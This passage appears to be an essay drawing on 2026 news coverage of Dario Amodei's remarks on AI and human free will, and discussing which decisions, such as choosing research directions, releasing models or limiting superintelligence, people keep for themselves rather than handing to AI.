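Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought that AI's freedom to build more powerful AI might need limits. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything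 different in their products". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Choosing research directions falls between governance and automation. Designing a drug for a chosen disease is a task, but deciding which diseases get funding affects who lives and who dies, and people usually expect a say in such decisions. The choice can also pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. This happens in practice when a laboratory approves every direction its AI system proposes, even if a person signs each form. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that many in the industry accept AI's growing control of institutions because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

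A company can also use AI to help decide whether to stop a project and still make the decision itself. For example, an AI system could help run alignment tests on a new model, while people set the standard the model must meet and judge whether the results meet it. It would then be clear who is responsible for releasing or withholding the model.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a similar position from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who says the company will hold back further scaling if necessary but cannot manage the risk alone. Such limits would mean deciding not to build some models at all. Nobody can run alignment tests on a model that does not exist,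 so the people making that decision would have to rely on forecasts, tests of weaker models and their own view of how much risk is acceptable.
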